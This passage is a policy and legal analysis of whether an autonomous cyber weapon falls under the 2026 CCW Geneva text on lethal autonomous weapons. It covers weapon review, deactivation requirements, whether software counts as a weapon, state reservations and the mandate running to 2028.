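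An AI agent is harder to review because its behavior may change after the review. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets. It considers weapons that change in unforeseen ways during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful however carefully people used them. That conclusion seems right for an agent free to choose any target it finds, but it is less convincing for one that can adapt its methods yet reach only one isolated military machine.

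The review also covers a type of weapon in its normal use, not each attack, so it would probably not reveal the airport's connection to the seventh site. A's staff would have to find that connection when they choose their targets. But reviewers can approve the program on conditions, for example that its operators must test the stop order on the current version before anyone activates it.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

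States have been discussing new rules for these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The chair of its expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report sets out elements for a possible agreement but does not decide whether it would be binding. He said the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, and a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects.

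The draft that states took into the final week also covered switching the weapons off. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the draft's components of human control and urged states to keep it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes what the final version lost, and deactivation is not on that list. This suggests, but only indirectly, that the provision survived. Like the 2024 draft in Section 3, a requirement to be able to "deactivate or neutralise" may also allow a weapon that only switches itself off.

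Other cuts could weaken an off-switch requirement. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. A program's design mostly determines whether anyone can stop it inside an opponent's network, but a rule that covers only use applies after the program has been designed. A commander could still comply by refusing to use a program without an off-switch, and if enough commanders did, designers would have a reason to add one.

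### Does the text cover software?

The group hasn't clearly settled whether its description covers software alone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described the weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components. Under that wording, a program with no missile or gun attached would qualify only if it were itself a weapon. The surrounding discussion leaned towards physical machines. At the March session, a UN research institute presented a field manual with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

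Shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the description on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he stressed "is capable of" and said that a system's purpose or primary function doesn't matter. This helps the case for including software, since a state couldn't avoid the description by calling its program a network tool. But it leaves open the earlier question of whether software can be a weapon.

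A's program might fall outside the description for a different reason. In den Bosch distinguished between a category of targets, within which the system chooses what to engage, and a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves. He said that a system that chooses within a category can still fit the description, which implies that one that attacks a specific group might not. A's operators listed all twelve missile sites by name. If those sites are a specific group, the program may not count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even though it decides when to attack without human approval. A program that searched B's network for anything resembling a missile site would fit the description, provided software counts. Drawing the line here is troubling because listing the missile sites does nothing to protect the airport.

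### Reservations and the mandate to 2028

Türkiye put several reservations on record before the text was adopted. It said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in it reflects only duties a state already has. It also said that the references to control and human judgement don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that one provision on human control allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. A state could use the same reasoning to defend an automatic strike-back.

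At the preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 percent. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

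The review conference in November ended in a compromise. According to News, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, but their proposal failed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

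States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. In a committee of the UN General Assembly in October, 163 of them supported a call for negotiations. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent, which most states joined after deciding that the convention's restrictions were too weak. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the states most likely to have a program like A's.
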